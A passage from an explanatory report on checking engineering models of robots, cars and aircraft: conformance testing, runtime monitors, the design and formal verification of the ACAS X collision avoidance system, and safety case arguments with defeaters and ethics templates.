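The assumption about actions is easy to break. Suppose a cell includes some positions with a free lane on the left and others beside a wall. If the simple model includes "swerve left" throughout the cell with a value of 9, and braking with a value of 6, it may rule out braking and yield a proof that the car ought to swerve, even beside the wall, where it cannot. The modeller has to split the cell or remove "swerve left" from it, but removing the option would break the assumption for the positions where the lane is free.

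An obligation checker cannot use the tutorial's vehicle model directly either. The model's controller is fixed, so the vehicle has no options, and the label on each transition only identifies a pair of cells. A checker that read these labels as actions would treat "end up in the cell ahead" and "end up in the cell to the left" as choices, even though which one happens may depend only on where in its cell the vehicle started. The modeller would need to build a separate set of transitions for each action the vehicle could choose.

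The graph that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use has one weight on each edge, but a transition between cells represents many detailed steps, which may have different weights. A modeller can calculate each action's best value using the highest weight on every edge and its worst value using the lowest. If values are minimums, discounted sums or long-run averages of the weights, the resulting range contains the action's true range.

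Removing loops can undo this. Suppose an action takes a drone to a hospital worth 10 in one to three steps, depending on where in a cell the drone starts. With a discount factor of 0.95, the action is worth between 8.6 and 9.5. Once the modeller removes the cell's loop, every path takes one step and the action is worth exactly 9.5. The checker would then discard an alternative that is certain to be worth 9, and might report an obligation that the drone does not have. The modeller should therefore compute values before removing loops.

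Exact ties can make the result fail if a checker replaces the interval test with the logic's own definition of dominance, under which one action can dominate another even if some of their values are equal. Suppose two actions are both worth 5, so neither dominates and both are optimal. A simple model might give one the range 4 to 5 and the other the range 5 to 6. Both ranges contain the true value, but the action with the higher range now dominates, and anything it alone guarantees becomes an obligation. The interval test keeps both actions because the bottom of the higher range is not greater than the top of the lower one.

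The deduction also does not cover probabilistic models, which Peper and colleagues leave to future work. The same conservative approach would still help in simple cases. For example, it would give the delivery robot's merged "pedestrian ahead" state a risk range of 1% to 10% instead of an average, so the robot would fail its 2% limit.

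## How do engineers test a model against the physical system?

A proof can connect a simple model to a detailed one, but it cannot establish that the detailed model matches the machine. Engineers have to check that by running the machine and comparing its measured behavior with the model. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) points out that they can check agreement on the samples they have but cannot prove it in general.

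### Searching for the worst mismatch

A real robot may follow its predicted path a little to one side and a little late, so a useful definition of conformance needs one tolerance for space and another for time. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues, 2014) uses ε for the first and τ for the second. A model and an implementation are (τ, ε)-close if every value recorded from either one is within ε of a value recorded from the other less than τ earlier or later.

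The time tolerance matters most when an output jumps. If a gear change comes 0.05 seconds later in one recording than in the other, the two engine speeds may differ by 1,000 revolutions per minute during that time, even though the recordings have the same shape.

Both tolerances can increase the safety margin needed in the proof. Suppose a delivery robot conforms to its model with ε = 0.3 metres and τ = 0.2 seconds, and it must stay 2 metres from a wall. An engineer must prove that the model stays 2.3 metres away. The time tolerance adds nothing, because the wall does not move. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second can cover another 0.3 metres in 0.2 seconds, so for pedestrians the proof needs 2.6 metres. To be sure that the robot reaches a doorway within 10 seconds, the engineer must prove that the model gets at least 0.3 metres inside the area that counts as the doorway within 9.8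 seconds.

Abbas and colleagues give three reasons for testing the machine against a model rather than directly against the specification. Bought-in components are often hard to inspect, parts of a specification exist only in plain-language test plans, and engineers leave most of a complex machine's behaviour unspecified. If the machine behaves like a model that engineers trust, its unspecified behaviour should be similar too. This is reasonable, but any confidence in the machine then depends on confidence in the model.

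Their program looks for a mismatch by giving both systems the same starting conditions and inputs. It scores each test by how close the pair comes to breaking the tolerance, and a negative score means they broke it. The program uses simulated annealing, a method that mixes random jumps with small improvements, to search for the inputs with the lowest score. It can also estimate the smallest ε that holds for a given τ by repeating the search with different tolerances.

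In one experiment, Abbas and colleagues compared a simple model of an automatic transmission with a much more detailed commercial engine model over 104 seconds of driving. With τ at 0.0005 seconds, the smallest ε was about 4.88. This number covers both engine speed in revolutions per minute and vehicle speed in miles per hour, so somebody has to decide how to weigh errors in one against errors in the other.

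Another experiment used a navigation problem with 16 modes and 15 altered versions of it. The two systems were allowed to be in different modes for at most half a second at a time. For each version, the researchers ran 20 searches of up to 500 tests, and they found violations in 12 of the 15. For one of those 12, only 13 of the 20 searches found the violation. The other seven each ran 500 tests and found nothing, so an engineer who had run only one of those seven would probably have concluded that the systems conformed.

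The search also showed that precision matters for the vertical boundaries between modes. Moving them caused a violation in the first test, while moving the horizontal boundaries never did. In all these experiments, however, the "implementation" was itself a simulation.

### Ranges instead of single predictions

More recent work uses measurements from real machines. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, start with an ordinary model that makes a single prediction and add uncertainty to its inputs, states and outputs. A program then looks for the smallest amount of uncertainty under which the model could have produced every measurement. They distinguish three standards:

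- Reachset conformance requires each measured output to lie within the range the model allows at that time. Claims that an output never enters an unsafe region then carry over to the machine.
- Trace conformance requires the whole sequence of measured outputs to be one possible run of the model. Claims about the order of events also carry over, if they concern only outputs.
- Simulation conformance requires one run to reproduce the internal states as well. Claims about those states carry over too, but engineers must be able to measure them.

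Suppose a model lets a robot pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but never switch sides. The real robot starts on the left and crosses to the right. At every moment it is somewhere the model allows, so the model is reachset-conformant. Yet the claim "the robot never changes sides" is true in the model and false of the real robot. This happens in practice. The models that Lützow and colleagues fitted for reachset conformance to a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor could not reproduce any new run from start to finish. The simulation-conformant model of the quadrotor could reproduce nearly all of its new runs, but its ranges were about 1.7 times as wide.

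These methods account for a mismatch between the model and the physical system by widening the range of outcomes the model allows. Suppose a model predicts that a robot stops in 1 metre, but in tests it takes between 0.92 and 1.15 metres. If the fitted range is symmetric about the prediction, it has to run from 0.85 to 1.15 metres. A robot that must stop half a metre from a wall then has to start braking 1.65 metres away instead of 1.5. The engineer doesn't add a separate margin to the specification, because the model already includes it.

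The tests also support a statistical guarantee. With 500 measured runs of the pendulum, engineers can be more than 99.9999% confident that the model covers at least 95% of new runs. Raising that coverage to 98% takes about 1,160 runs. The guarantee holds only if the new runs come from the same distribution as the tests, so it lapses if operating conditions change.

For a KUKA industrial robot, Lützow and colleagues fitted a trace-conformant model to 200 short recordings, and it reproduced about 98% of new ones. This is a good result for a real machine, but each recording lasts only about half a second. At a 2% failure rate, the robot would depart from its model in about 144 of the 7,200 half-second periods in an hour, though perhaps only slightly.

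In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), Lützow, Urbano and colleagues tested a car brake on a bench at different temperatures and with dry, wet and corroded surfaces. They fitted a model to six tests, and its predicted ranges also enclosed the measurements from two others. Then they doubled a setting in the software that controls the brake pressure. The pressure rose faster and left the predicted range between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds after the start. They used one new test to widen the model's uncertainty, so the model necessarily enclosed that test's measurements.

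The bench study is a demonstration, as the paper acknowledges. Under the paper's formula, a model covers on average at least 1 − p/(n + 1) of new tests, where p is the number of fitted parameters and n is the number of tests. With six tests and six fitted bounds, that minimum is only 14%. All eight original tests used the same braking pressure from the same speed, so they provide little evidence about gentle braking.

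The same work shows more generally that joining reachset-conformant models produces a reachset-conformant model. For example, if the models of a brake's hydraulics and of its friction surfaces each conform, so does the model that combines them. Suppliers can therefore test their components separately, although the combined model's ranges are usually wider than those of a model fitted to the whole brake.

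### Comparing probabilities

Ranges don't show how likely each outcome is, so they cannot support a claim such as "the drone avoids the playground with probability at least 0.75". In *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wang, Zarei and colleagues (2021) count two systems as conformant if their probabilities of satisfying each specification in a chosen set differ by less than a number c. To guarantee that a claim like this carries over to the real system, the probability in the model must exceed the required one by at least c. In the model with a 10% chance of a gust, the drone has a 0.81 chance of avoiding the playground. If c is 0.05, the real drone's chance is above 0.76, so the claim carries over. If c is 0.1, the real drone's chance is only guaranteed to be above 0.71, which is not enough.

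Wang and colleagues compare whole distributions, such as the time an engine takes to reach its working mixture of air and fuel. Their statistical test measures the largest gap between the two distributions, so one comparison covers every possible deadline. They found that a widely used simplified model of a Toyota powertrain did not conform to the full model in its start-up time. A simplified power-grid model also failed to conform in its largest voltage deviation. In a lane-keeping task, a car controlled by a sufficiently large neural network settled into its lane about as quickly as one using the slower-to-compute controller the network might replace, while a car controlled by a small network could fail to do so.

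The same definition can compare one machine under two sets of conditions. Wang and colleagues mention the Volkswagen scandal, in which emissions software behaved differently in the laboratory and on the road. A model of the laboratory behaviour could have matched every laboratory test perfectly.

### Checking the model while the machine runs

Tests before deployment cannot cover a floor that becomes wet a year later. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, therefore developed a way to check the model continuously. Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at 1 metre per second. Its controller chooses a new acceleration every 0.1 seconds, and full braking slows it by 2 m/s². The method has five steps:

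1. An engineer proves that the model robot never hits the wall, whichever of the permitted commands its controller chooses.
2. The engineer writes down the condition that some run of the model leads from one set of measurements to the next.
3. A second proof turns this condition, which may involve differential equations, into arithmetic that a computer can evaluate quickly. After 0.1 seconds of full braking, for example, the speed must have fallen by 0.2 metres per second.
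4. While the robot runs, a monitor evaluates the arithmetic for each new command and each new set of measurements.
5. If the condition fails, a fallback such as an emergency stop takes over.

Engineers had used monitors with fallbacks before. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), these monitors differ because they come from the verified model, are themselves proved correct, and check the physics as well as the controller.

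The monitor checks a command before it reaches the motors. At 1 metre per second, the robot needs 0.25 metres to stop. If it first accelerates at 1 m/s² for one cycle, it needs about 0.41 metres, so the monitor blocks that command when the wall is closer than that. Checking only whether the robot has touched the wall would be useless. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) explains that an ordinary program can stop and handle an error, but a physical machine cannot go back in time and try something else.

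Suppose the floor is wet, and after 0.1 seconds of full braking the speed has fallen only to 0.95 metres per second instead of 0.8. No run of the model produces this result, so the monitor raises an alarm.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that the fallback preserves safety after a bad command, because it replaces the command before anything moves. Their theorem for a physical mismatch is weaker, because it assumes that the fallback acts at the start of the mismatch and that the physics then follows the model. On the wet floor, the monitor detects the problem only from its effects, and the emergency stop relies on the same slipping wheels. If the robot keeps slowing at only 0.5 m/s², it will travel another 0.9 metres.

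Real brakes and sensors are inexact, so the 2018 work adds tolerances for both. If the actual deceleration may differ from the command by 0.3 m/s², the monitor accepts any speed between 0.77 and 0.83 m/s after one cycle of full braking. The safety proof must then assume braking of only 1.7 m/s², which increases the stopping distance from 25 to 29 cm. A wider tolerance causes fewer false alarms but requires more room to stop.

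In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs to the program that runs on the machine and tested the result on ordinary robot hardware. Once the software is verified, safety depends on whether the model describes the environment accurately, which the monitors check as the robot moves.

### Monitors for the other assumptions

An assumption can also be false even when the model allows every step that engineers observe. If a model gives a 10% chance that a gust pushes the drone over the playground on each pass, one such gust is consistent with it, and so are two in a row. Engineers can detect that the true chance is 15% only by counting gusts over many passes. A standard statistical test with a 5% rate of false alarms needs about 250 passes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At two passes per flight, that is 125 flights, and the drone would have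 gone over the playground on about 35 of them.

Engineers therefore need to plan what happens when a monitor detects something. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends stating, for each assumption, the signal that tests it, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the alarm. For the drone, somebody has to decide how many gusts are too many and who may ground it. The monitor can also fail, for example because its data are out of date or it raises so many alerts that people ignore them.

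Some monitors learn to recognise trouble from examples. A survey, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), describes run-time monitoring as a way to handle much larger systems in exchange for weaker guarantees. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports one learned monitor's results in simulation and on a real robot:

| | Sorting a toolbox (simulated) | Packing reels (real robot) |
|---|---|---|
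| Trials | 40 | 40 |
| Failures | 12 | 18 |
| Failures detected | 11 | 15 |
| Successful recoveries | 11 | 13 |
| Trials completed | 39 | 35 |

The real robot performed different tasks from the simulated one, so its lower figures do not measure the gap between simulation and reality. The monitor did not trigger any unnecessary recoveries in either setting. Each judgement takes about 0.2 seconds, which is fast enough for packing reels. A robot driving towards a wall at 1 metre per second would cover 20 centimetres in that time, which is most of its normal stopping distance.

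### Models built from test records

Engineers can also reverse the usual order and build the model from the tests. In *Conservative Hybrid Automata from Development Artifacts*, Metzger, Schmitt and Schwenger (2022) use recordings of test runs and the specification for the system's run-time monitor, both of which a careful project already has. An aircraft's monitor needs different rules for take-off, cruising and landing, so its specification divides a flight into phases. Their program uses these phases as a rough outline of the model, adds detailed modes from the recordings, and merges modes that allow the same sequences of events.

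The resulting model is provably conservative, assuming that the specification is a coarser description of the same system, that it agrees with the system about when phases change, and that the recordings contain enough information about the possible sequences of events. Seven well-chosen recordings, or about 35 random ones, were enough to perfectly reconstruct a system with 14 modes.

The third assumption is the hardest to check from the recordings alone. In the researchers' example, an aircraft takes longer to descend in windy weather. If every test landing was on a calm day, the recordings contain neither the longer descent nor any sign that it is missing. The method also affects who chooses the state abstraction, because the abstraction's outline comes from whoever wrote the monitoring rules. They may have been thinking about alarms rather than a model that others would later use for proofs.

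### What the measurements leave out

All these methods compare only quantities that someone chose to record. For the industrial robot, these are joint angles, joint velocities and motor torques. If the model has the friction wrong, one of these measurements will probably leave its predicted range eventually. But a person standing beside the robot doesn't change any of them, so the arm could swing towards that person exactly as the model predicts. The measurements might not show that anyone was there until the arm hit them and an unexplained force acted on a joint.

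Fitting a model to measurements can make an omission harder to see. Suppose children often push a delivery robot, which makes its position harder to predict. The fitting program will widen the model's uncertainty until the model covers the recordings and so conforms again. Proofs about the model will then allow for larger disturbances. But the model still doesn't represent children, so no specification written for it can require the robot to avoid hurting them.

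A model with merged states can pass these tests too. The delivery robot's merged state "pedestrian ahead" had an average near-miss risk of 1.45%, which hid the much higher risk to wheelchair users. If the test log also records only "pedestrian ahead", and wheelchair users are as common as the model assumes, the measured rate will also be close to 1.45%. More tests will tend to bring the two figures closer together. The difference between the groups will appear only if the log records which pedestrians use wheelchairs, and engineers have little reason to record that unless they already suspect it matters.

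## How was the model behind aircraft collision avoidance chosen and checked?

Airliners around the world carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote its rules by hand. In 2009 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began work on a successor, ACAS X, whose advice comes from a Markov decision process. The project's papers record who chose the states and costs, and how others checked the result.

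One reason for the change was a collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. TCAS told one pilot to climb and the other to descend, but the pilot told to climb obeyed an air traffic controller and descended too. According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), TCAS assumes that pilots behave in one predictable way, but radar records show that they don't. An MDP can instead give each possible pilot response a probability.

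### Five variables

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, describe an early version from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Its state has five variables:

- the other aircraft's relative altitude, from −1,000 to 1,000 feet in steps of 100;
- the climb rate of the pilot's own aircraft, from −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute in steps of 250;
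- the climb rate of the other aircraft, called the intruder, on the same scale;
- the time until the two are closest horizontally, from 0 to 40 seconds in steps of one second;
- the advisory in force and the time until the pilot responds, with 23 possible values.

Together these give 8.7 million states. The harm to avoid is a near mid-air collision, which aviation engineers define as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

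A program computes the advice by working backwards from the moment of closest approach, when each state either is or isn't a near collision. For each state one second earlier, it calculates the expected cost of every available advisory and keeps the lowest cost. It repeats this for all 40 seconds and stores the costs in a table, which the onboard system reads once a second.

The aircraft interpolates between grid points, which can blur the definition of harm. If the program applies the 100-foot limit at the grid points, only the point with no altitude difference counts as a near collision. A miss by 90 feet then gets a tenth of the penalty for a direct hit, although both are near collisions. A later version used 50-foot steps at close range.

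The assumed pilot response also affects the advice. In the early version, the pilot does nothing for exactly five seconds after a first advisory, then accelerates at a quarter of gravitational acceleration. The computed logic therefore never issues a first alert in the last five seconds, because the modeled pilot would respond too late, though a real pilot might react sooner. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer replaced the fixed response with a range of possible ones, and ACAS X adopted this approach.

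### The cost of an alert

The 2011 version assigns a penalty of 1 to a near collision and 0.01 to a first alert. Reversing an advisory adds 0.01, and demanding a steeper climb or descent adds 0.009. Each second without an alert subtracts 0.0001. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say they chose these values "somewhat arbitrarily", while keeping the penalty for alerts small compared with that for collisions. For the three-dimensional version in the same report, they cut the alert penalty to 0.001, so that one near collision counted as much as a thousand alerts instead of a hundred.

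Alerts need some penalty because too many of them disrupt traffic, can send an aircraft towards a third one, and teach pilots to ignore the system. But the size of that penalty can determine what the pilot hears. In one simulated encounter, the expected penalty was 0.012 for "descend", 0.013 for no alert and 0.020 for "climb". The system told the pilot to descend because that option scored 0.001 lower than no alert.

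The report also tested a more cautious logic, which plans for the worst of three assumptions about how erratically aircraft move. These are its results per 10,000 simulated close encounters:

| Logic | Near collisions | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS | 113 | 9,290 |
| Cautious logic, alert cost 0.01 | 3 | 9,630 |
| Cautious logic, alert cost 0.1 | 29 | 8,310 |

Raising the penalty for alerts tenfold removed about 1,300 alerts and added 26 near collisions, or one for every 50 alerts avoided. Only the version with the higher penalty has both fewer alerts and fewer near collisions than TCAS, but it has about ten times as many near collisions as the version with the lower penalty.

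For ACAS X, a team from several organisations set the balance between alerts and near collisions. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes nine rounds of adjustment in fifteen months. In each round, the team simulated ACAS X and the older system, TCAS, listed where ACAS X fell short, changed the penalties and computed a new table. ACAS X had to match or beat TCAS on every measure, including how often it reversed its advice, because pilots find reversals confusing.

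The first three versions issued fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but more alerts that required a climb or descent. The team therefore raised the general penalty for alerts and added a penalty that grows with the difference between the advised climb rate and the current one. By the ninth round, the risk of a near collision was 59% lower than with TCAS, and there were 28% fewer alerts that required a climb or descent. The total number of alerts fell by 59% according to the paper's abstract, but by 50% according to its text.

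The team worked backwards from acceptable behaviour to the costs that produce it, much as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas propose to do for a car's obligations. The behaviour therefore has to be justified by the simulations and by the decision to treat TCAS as the minimum standard.

The 2011 cost table also assigns the same cost, 1, to a near collision that the system causes and to one that it fails to prevent, though many people think it worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. Holland and colleagues estimate that for every 1,000 near collisions that would happen with no system, about 15 happen with ACAS X. The system fails to prevent about seven of these and causes about eight, which would not otherwise have happened. Engineers make the distinction afterwards, by looking more closely at the near collisions that the system causes.

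### Regions proved safe

The finished table was too large to verify directly. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, instead proved which advice would be safe and compared the table with it. They worked with the ACAS X developers and used a hybrid model, which combines continuous motion with discrete advisories. It contains no probabilities and no cost for alerts, so errors in the MDP do not carry over into the proof. The method has four steps:

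1. Calculate the path of a pilot who complies as weakly as the advisory allows. For "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", the aircraft accelerates upwards at the minimum rate, then climbs in a straight line. Any other pilot who complies will be on or above this path.
2. Move the near-collision zone, which is shaped like a hockey puck, along the path. An intruder that stays below or to the side of every position of the puck is in the safe region for that advisory.
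3. Prove with a theorem prover that no near collision can occur in the model if the system issues only advisories that are safe in this sense.
4. Check the table's advice against the safe regions at every grid point.

The proof assumes that the system knows both aircraft's positions and speeds exactly, that neither aircraft turns, and that the intruder keeps a constant climb rate and has no collision avoidance system of its own. Jeannin and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that most aircraft fly straight most of the time.

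By then the table had seven dimensions and about 649 billion grid points. With a three-second pilot delay, 2.3% of the points were counterexamples, where the table's advice was not provably safe but some other advisory was. The other 97.7% includes points where no advisory was provably safe, so it is not the share proved safe. The 2.3% is also not the chance of bad advice in flight, because the designers placed grid points closer together where danger is greater, and the count weights rare and common situations equally.

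Many counterexamples were false alarms, because ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore verifies a second set of regions, in which an advisory is acceptable if a later one can still prevent a near collision. With a three-second delay and the same limit on the pilot's acceleration, the number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to 278 million.

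Some of the counterexamples were real faults. In one, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. An intruder 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher is descending at the same rate. If both continue, they reach the same altitude after 12 seconds, still about 1,800 feet apart horizontally. The table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who obeyed immediately would level off and pass within 67 feet of the intruder's altitude about 20 seconds later, unless the system changed its advice.

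Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to poor estimates of when the aircraft would be closest, and reported that the developers were improving those estimates. According to the 2016 paper, the developers had independently found this kind of fault through simulation. Finding the same fault by two different methods is good evidence that both work. The developers also received other counterexamples to use as stress tests.

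Jeannin and colleagues proved the safe regions correct but compared them with the table only at its grid points. Between those points, interpolation can select an advisory that is not the best at any surrounding point, so they call the comparison a thorough test and not a verification. The comparison also ignores the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight for nearby ground and for coordination with other aircraft. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) removes another limitation by letting the intruder's pilot make independent decisions.

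### Recorded and simulated traffic

Mid-air collisions are too rare for engineers to measure the risk from actual flights. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) gives a rate for jet transport of about one collision per 100 million flight hours. Engineers therefore use encounter models, which generate millions of artificial encounters with the same statistical features as recorded ones. Lincoln Laboratory built its model of US airspace from nine months of radar data. The model represents 16 variables, including airspeed and type of aircraft, and has a different structure from the MDP, so testing with it can expose assumptions that hold only in the MDP.

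The team also replayed more than 100,000 real encounters from 21 busy areas around airports. These show how the system would behave in actual traffic, but they are a weak basis for comparing alert rates because they come from occasions when TCAS issued an alert. The count leaves out any alerts ACAS X would issue when TCAS did not, so the reported fall in alerts may be larger than the fall pilots would experience.

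Simulations of particular procedures exposed a gap in the MDP. When two aircraft approached parallel runways, ACAS X issued 2,783 more alerts than TCAS, an increase of more than a third. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that they had not modelled parallel approaches explicitly, because these are dangerous only if somebody makes a mistake. They fixed this by adding a separate table for such approaches. The team knew to test for the problem because years of monitoring TCAS had shown that parallel runways cause many unnecessary alerts.

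The FAA planned a flight test for August 2013 in which one of its own aircraft would carry a prototype in place of TCAS and fly arranged encounters with other aircraft. Test pilots would say whether each alert was acceptable, which a simulation cannot establish. The standards bodies RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe were due to start writing formal standards that October.

### What made these checks possible

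ACAS X gives only vertical advice, so a few variables describe most of what matters, and the physics is well understood. An airliner cannot suddenly change altitude, so a proof can cover every response a pilot might make within stated limits. Radar had recorded how aircraft actually move, including in encounters the designers might not have imagined.

Engineers had also agreed on what counted as harm long before they built the MDP. The 500-foot and 100-foot limits are conventions, and a pass at 101 feet is hardly safer than one at 99, but they let every group count the same events. Finally, the FAA ran the programme and could settle disagreements about the MDP's costs. Having TCAS as a baseline made the FAA's task easier, because the team could check whether the new system was better without first deciding how much risk is acceptable.

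### What the state left out

None of the five variables records who is on board, so the penalty for a near collision is 1 whether the aircraft carry two people or six hundred. The state also leaves out the air traffic controller's instructions, which mattered at Überlingen, and any third aircraft. Later versions handle multiple aircraft by combining the results for each intruder.

The number of people on board matters more now that ACAS X has several versions. MGHPCC's *ACAS X* lists versions for airliners (Xa), large drones (Xu), small drones (sXu), and helicopters and urban air vehicles (Xr). Under the 2011 costs, a near collision between two drones with nobody on board would count the same as one between two full airliners. Engineers tune each version separately, so they can change this, but only if someone decides how much to penalize a near collision involving an empty aircraft.

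In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues expected ACAS X to enter service around 2020. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025) describes it as "being tested" at the laboratory. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* (2025) argues that ACAS X might have prevented the accident. The aircraft were flying low near the airport, and height above the ground is another variable missing from the MDP. ACAS X accounts for height through the corrections made in flight, but the comparison with the safe regions did not cover those corrections.

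## How does a safety case defend a model, and how have such defences failed?

The evidence about ACAS X came from proofs, simulations and recorded traffic, and no single piece of it settles whether the system is fit to use. Someone has to combine the pieces and explain why they are enough. In British defence, rail and nuclear power, and increasingly in the car industry, engineers do this in a safety case. According to ASEMS, the UK defence ministry's safety guidance, a safety case should document evidence that "all identified risks are tolerable". A risk that nobody has put into the model will not be among those identified.

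A safety case consists of claims, evidence such as proofs and test records, and arguments that connect the two. It also states its context (the setting and use it covers) and the assumptions it relies on but does not support. Engineers usually draw all this as a tree. The notations for these trees date from the 1990s, according to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020).

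Suppose the makers of the delivery robot have verified that, in their model M, the robot ought to keep the risk of a near miss below 2% in every state. A short safety case might run as follows:

- Top claim: the robot is safe enough for pedestrians.
- Context: the pavements of one town centre, in daylight and dry weather.
- Claim 1: in M, the robot ought to keep the risk below 2%. The evidence is the model checker's output.
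- Claim 2: in M, the robot does what it ought to do. This needs a second proof.
- Claim 3: M is adequate for this purpose.
- Claim 4: the robot on the street runs the software and has the hardware that M describes.
- Claim 5: a 2% risk is acceptable, including to the people who bear it.
- Assumption: nobody deliberately blocks the robot's sensors.

Claim 3 needs the longest argument. The makers have to show that the states separate people whose risks differ, that the label "near miss" covers the events pedestrians would call near misses, that the probabilities are right, and that any simplification is conservative. Conformance tests mainly support the point about probabilities. A proof can make a reviewer almost certain of claim 1, but if they are only 80% sure of claim 3, they cannot be more than 80% sure that the whole argument is sound.

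The makers could also move "M is adequate" from the claims to the assumptions, where it needs no evidence. The argument would still be valid, but it would no longer support the point most likely to be wrong.

### What the standards ask for

DO-333, published in 2011, supplements the main standard for aircraft software and explains when a formal proof can replace some of the usual tests. The applicant must use a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, justify the soundness of the method, and describe and justify every assumption behind the analysis, such as the range of the input data. This covers part of claim 3. But DO-333 is about whether software meets its requirements, and engineers settle most of those requirements in a separate safety assessment of the whole aircraft.

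ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm that road vehicles cause because their design cannot cope with a situation, even though nothing has broken. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers must make the known hazardous scenarios safe enough and look for unknown ones. A model checker is little help in that search because it explores only situations the model already contains.

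UL 4600 (2020) requires a safety case for an autonomous product. It lists many topics that the case must address, and it calls for independent assessment and for measurements in service that could reveal a false assumption. Under ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers AI in road vehicles, developers should derive safety requirements for each AI component, control the quality of its data and argue that the component meets the requirements. The data matter because a component trained on images labelled only "pedestrian" may never learn to tell wheelchair users from other pedestrians.

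All four documents require developers to justify their choices, but none lists states or labels that would be right for every product.

### Recording the reasons for doubt

A defeater is a reason why a claim in a safety case may be false or unsupported. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made the search for defeaters central to their method, *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want people who write safety cases to look for defeaters, record them, and write "countercases" that argue for the opposite conclusion.

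*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, reasons to doubt the support for it. If the claim is that no group of pedestrians faces more than a 2% risk from the robot, a trial in which wheelchair users had near misses in 10% of encounters would be a rebutting defeater. A robot log that does not distinguish one group from another would be an undercutting defeater.

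*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes three ways to deal with a defeater. The first is to defeat it, for example with a separate trial that shows the risk to wheelchair users is low. The second is to mitigate it, perhaps by making the robot slow down for everyone. The third is to accept it as a residual doubt. The paper applies this method to a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, where one doubt was whether monitoring would detect misuse in time. It assumes for the sake of the exercise that this doubt is minor, and the method then allows an analyst to ignore it when weighing the rest of the evidence.

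Much therefore depends on what "minor" covers. Bloomfield and Rushby do not say how strong the evidence must be before a claim counts as supported, so the people who write the safety case have to decide. Their decision can shift risk onto others, just as the choice of state abstraction can.

Assurance 2.0 also uses confirmation measures, which indicate how strongly evidence supports a claim. One common kind compares the probability of the evidence if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false. By this measure, the robot's log gives no support to the claim that every group is below 2%, because an overall rate of 1.45% is about equally probable whether or not wheelchair users face a much higher risk than everyone else.

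If 5% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, a log of 10,000 encounters that recorded wheelchair use would contain about 500 with wheelchair users. About 50 of these would be near misses if wheelchair users' risk of a near miss were 10%, but ten or fewer would be if the risk were at most 2%. An engineer can therefore use a confirmation measure to identify which evidence is worth collecting, provided that someone has thought of the rival explanation.

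The method also favours deductive arguments, in which the smaller claims, if true, guarantee the larger one. Any gap in the argument then has to appear as a separate claim. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) adds that confidence in a case cannot be reduced to a single measurement.

### A safety case for ethics

Claim 5, that the risk is acceptable to the people who bear it, is about ethics, and safety engineers have no standard test for it. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) proposes a template for arguing such claims. Its top claim is that using a particular system in a particular setting is ethically acceptable. The argument for that claim uses four principles familiar from medical ethics: justice, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding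 harm) and respect for human autonomy. Transparency has a supporting role. The paper applies the template to an imaginary robotaxi service in a city centre.

For the delivery robot, the principle of justice would require an argument about how benefits and risks are shared. The merged state "pedestrian ahead" could not support that argument because it doesn't show who bears the risk. An ethics case can therefore give engineers a reason to redefine the states, which a specification written in terms of the existing states cannot do.

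Porter and colleagues intend the template to be used both to justify claims and to challenge them, and they expect regulators and operators to use it as well as developers. The template does not determine how much benefit to customers would justify a given risk to passers-by, but it gives critics a specific place to object, which a list of forbidden states does not.

### Nimrod: a hazard left open

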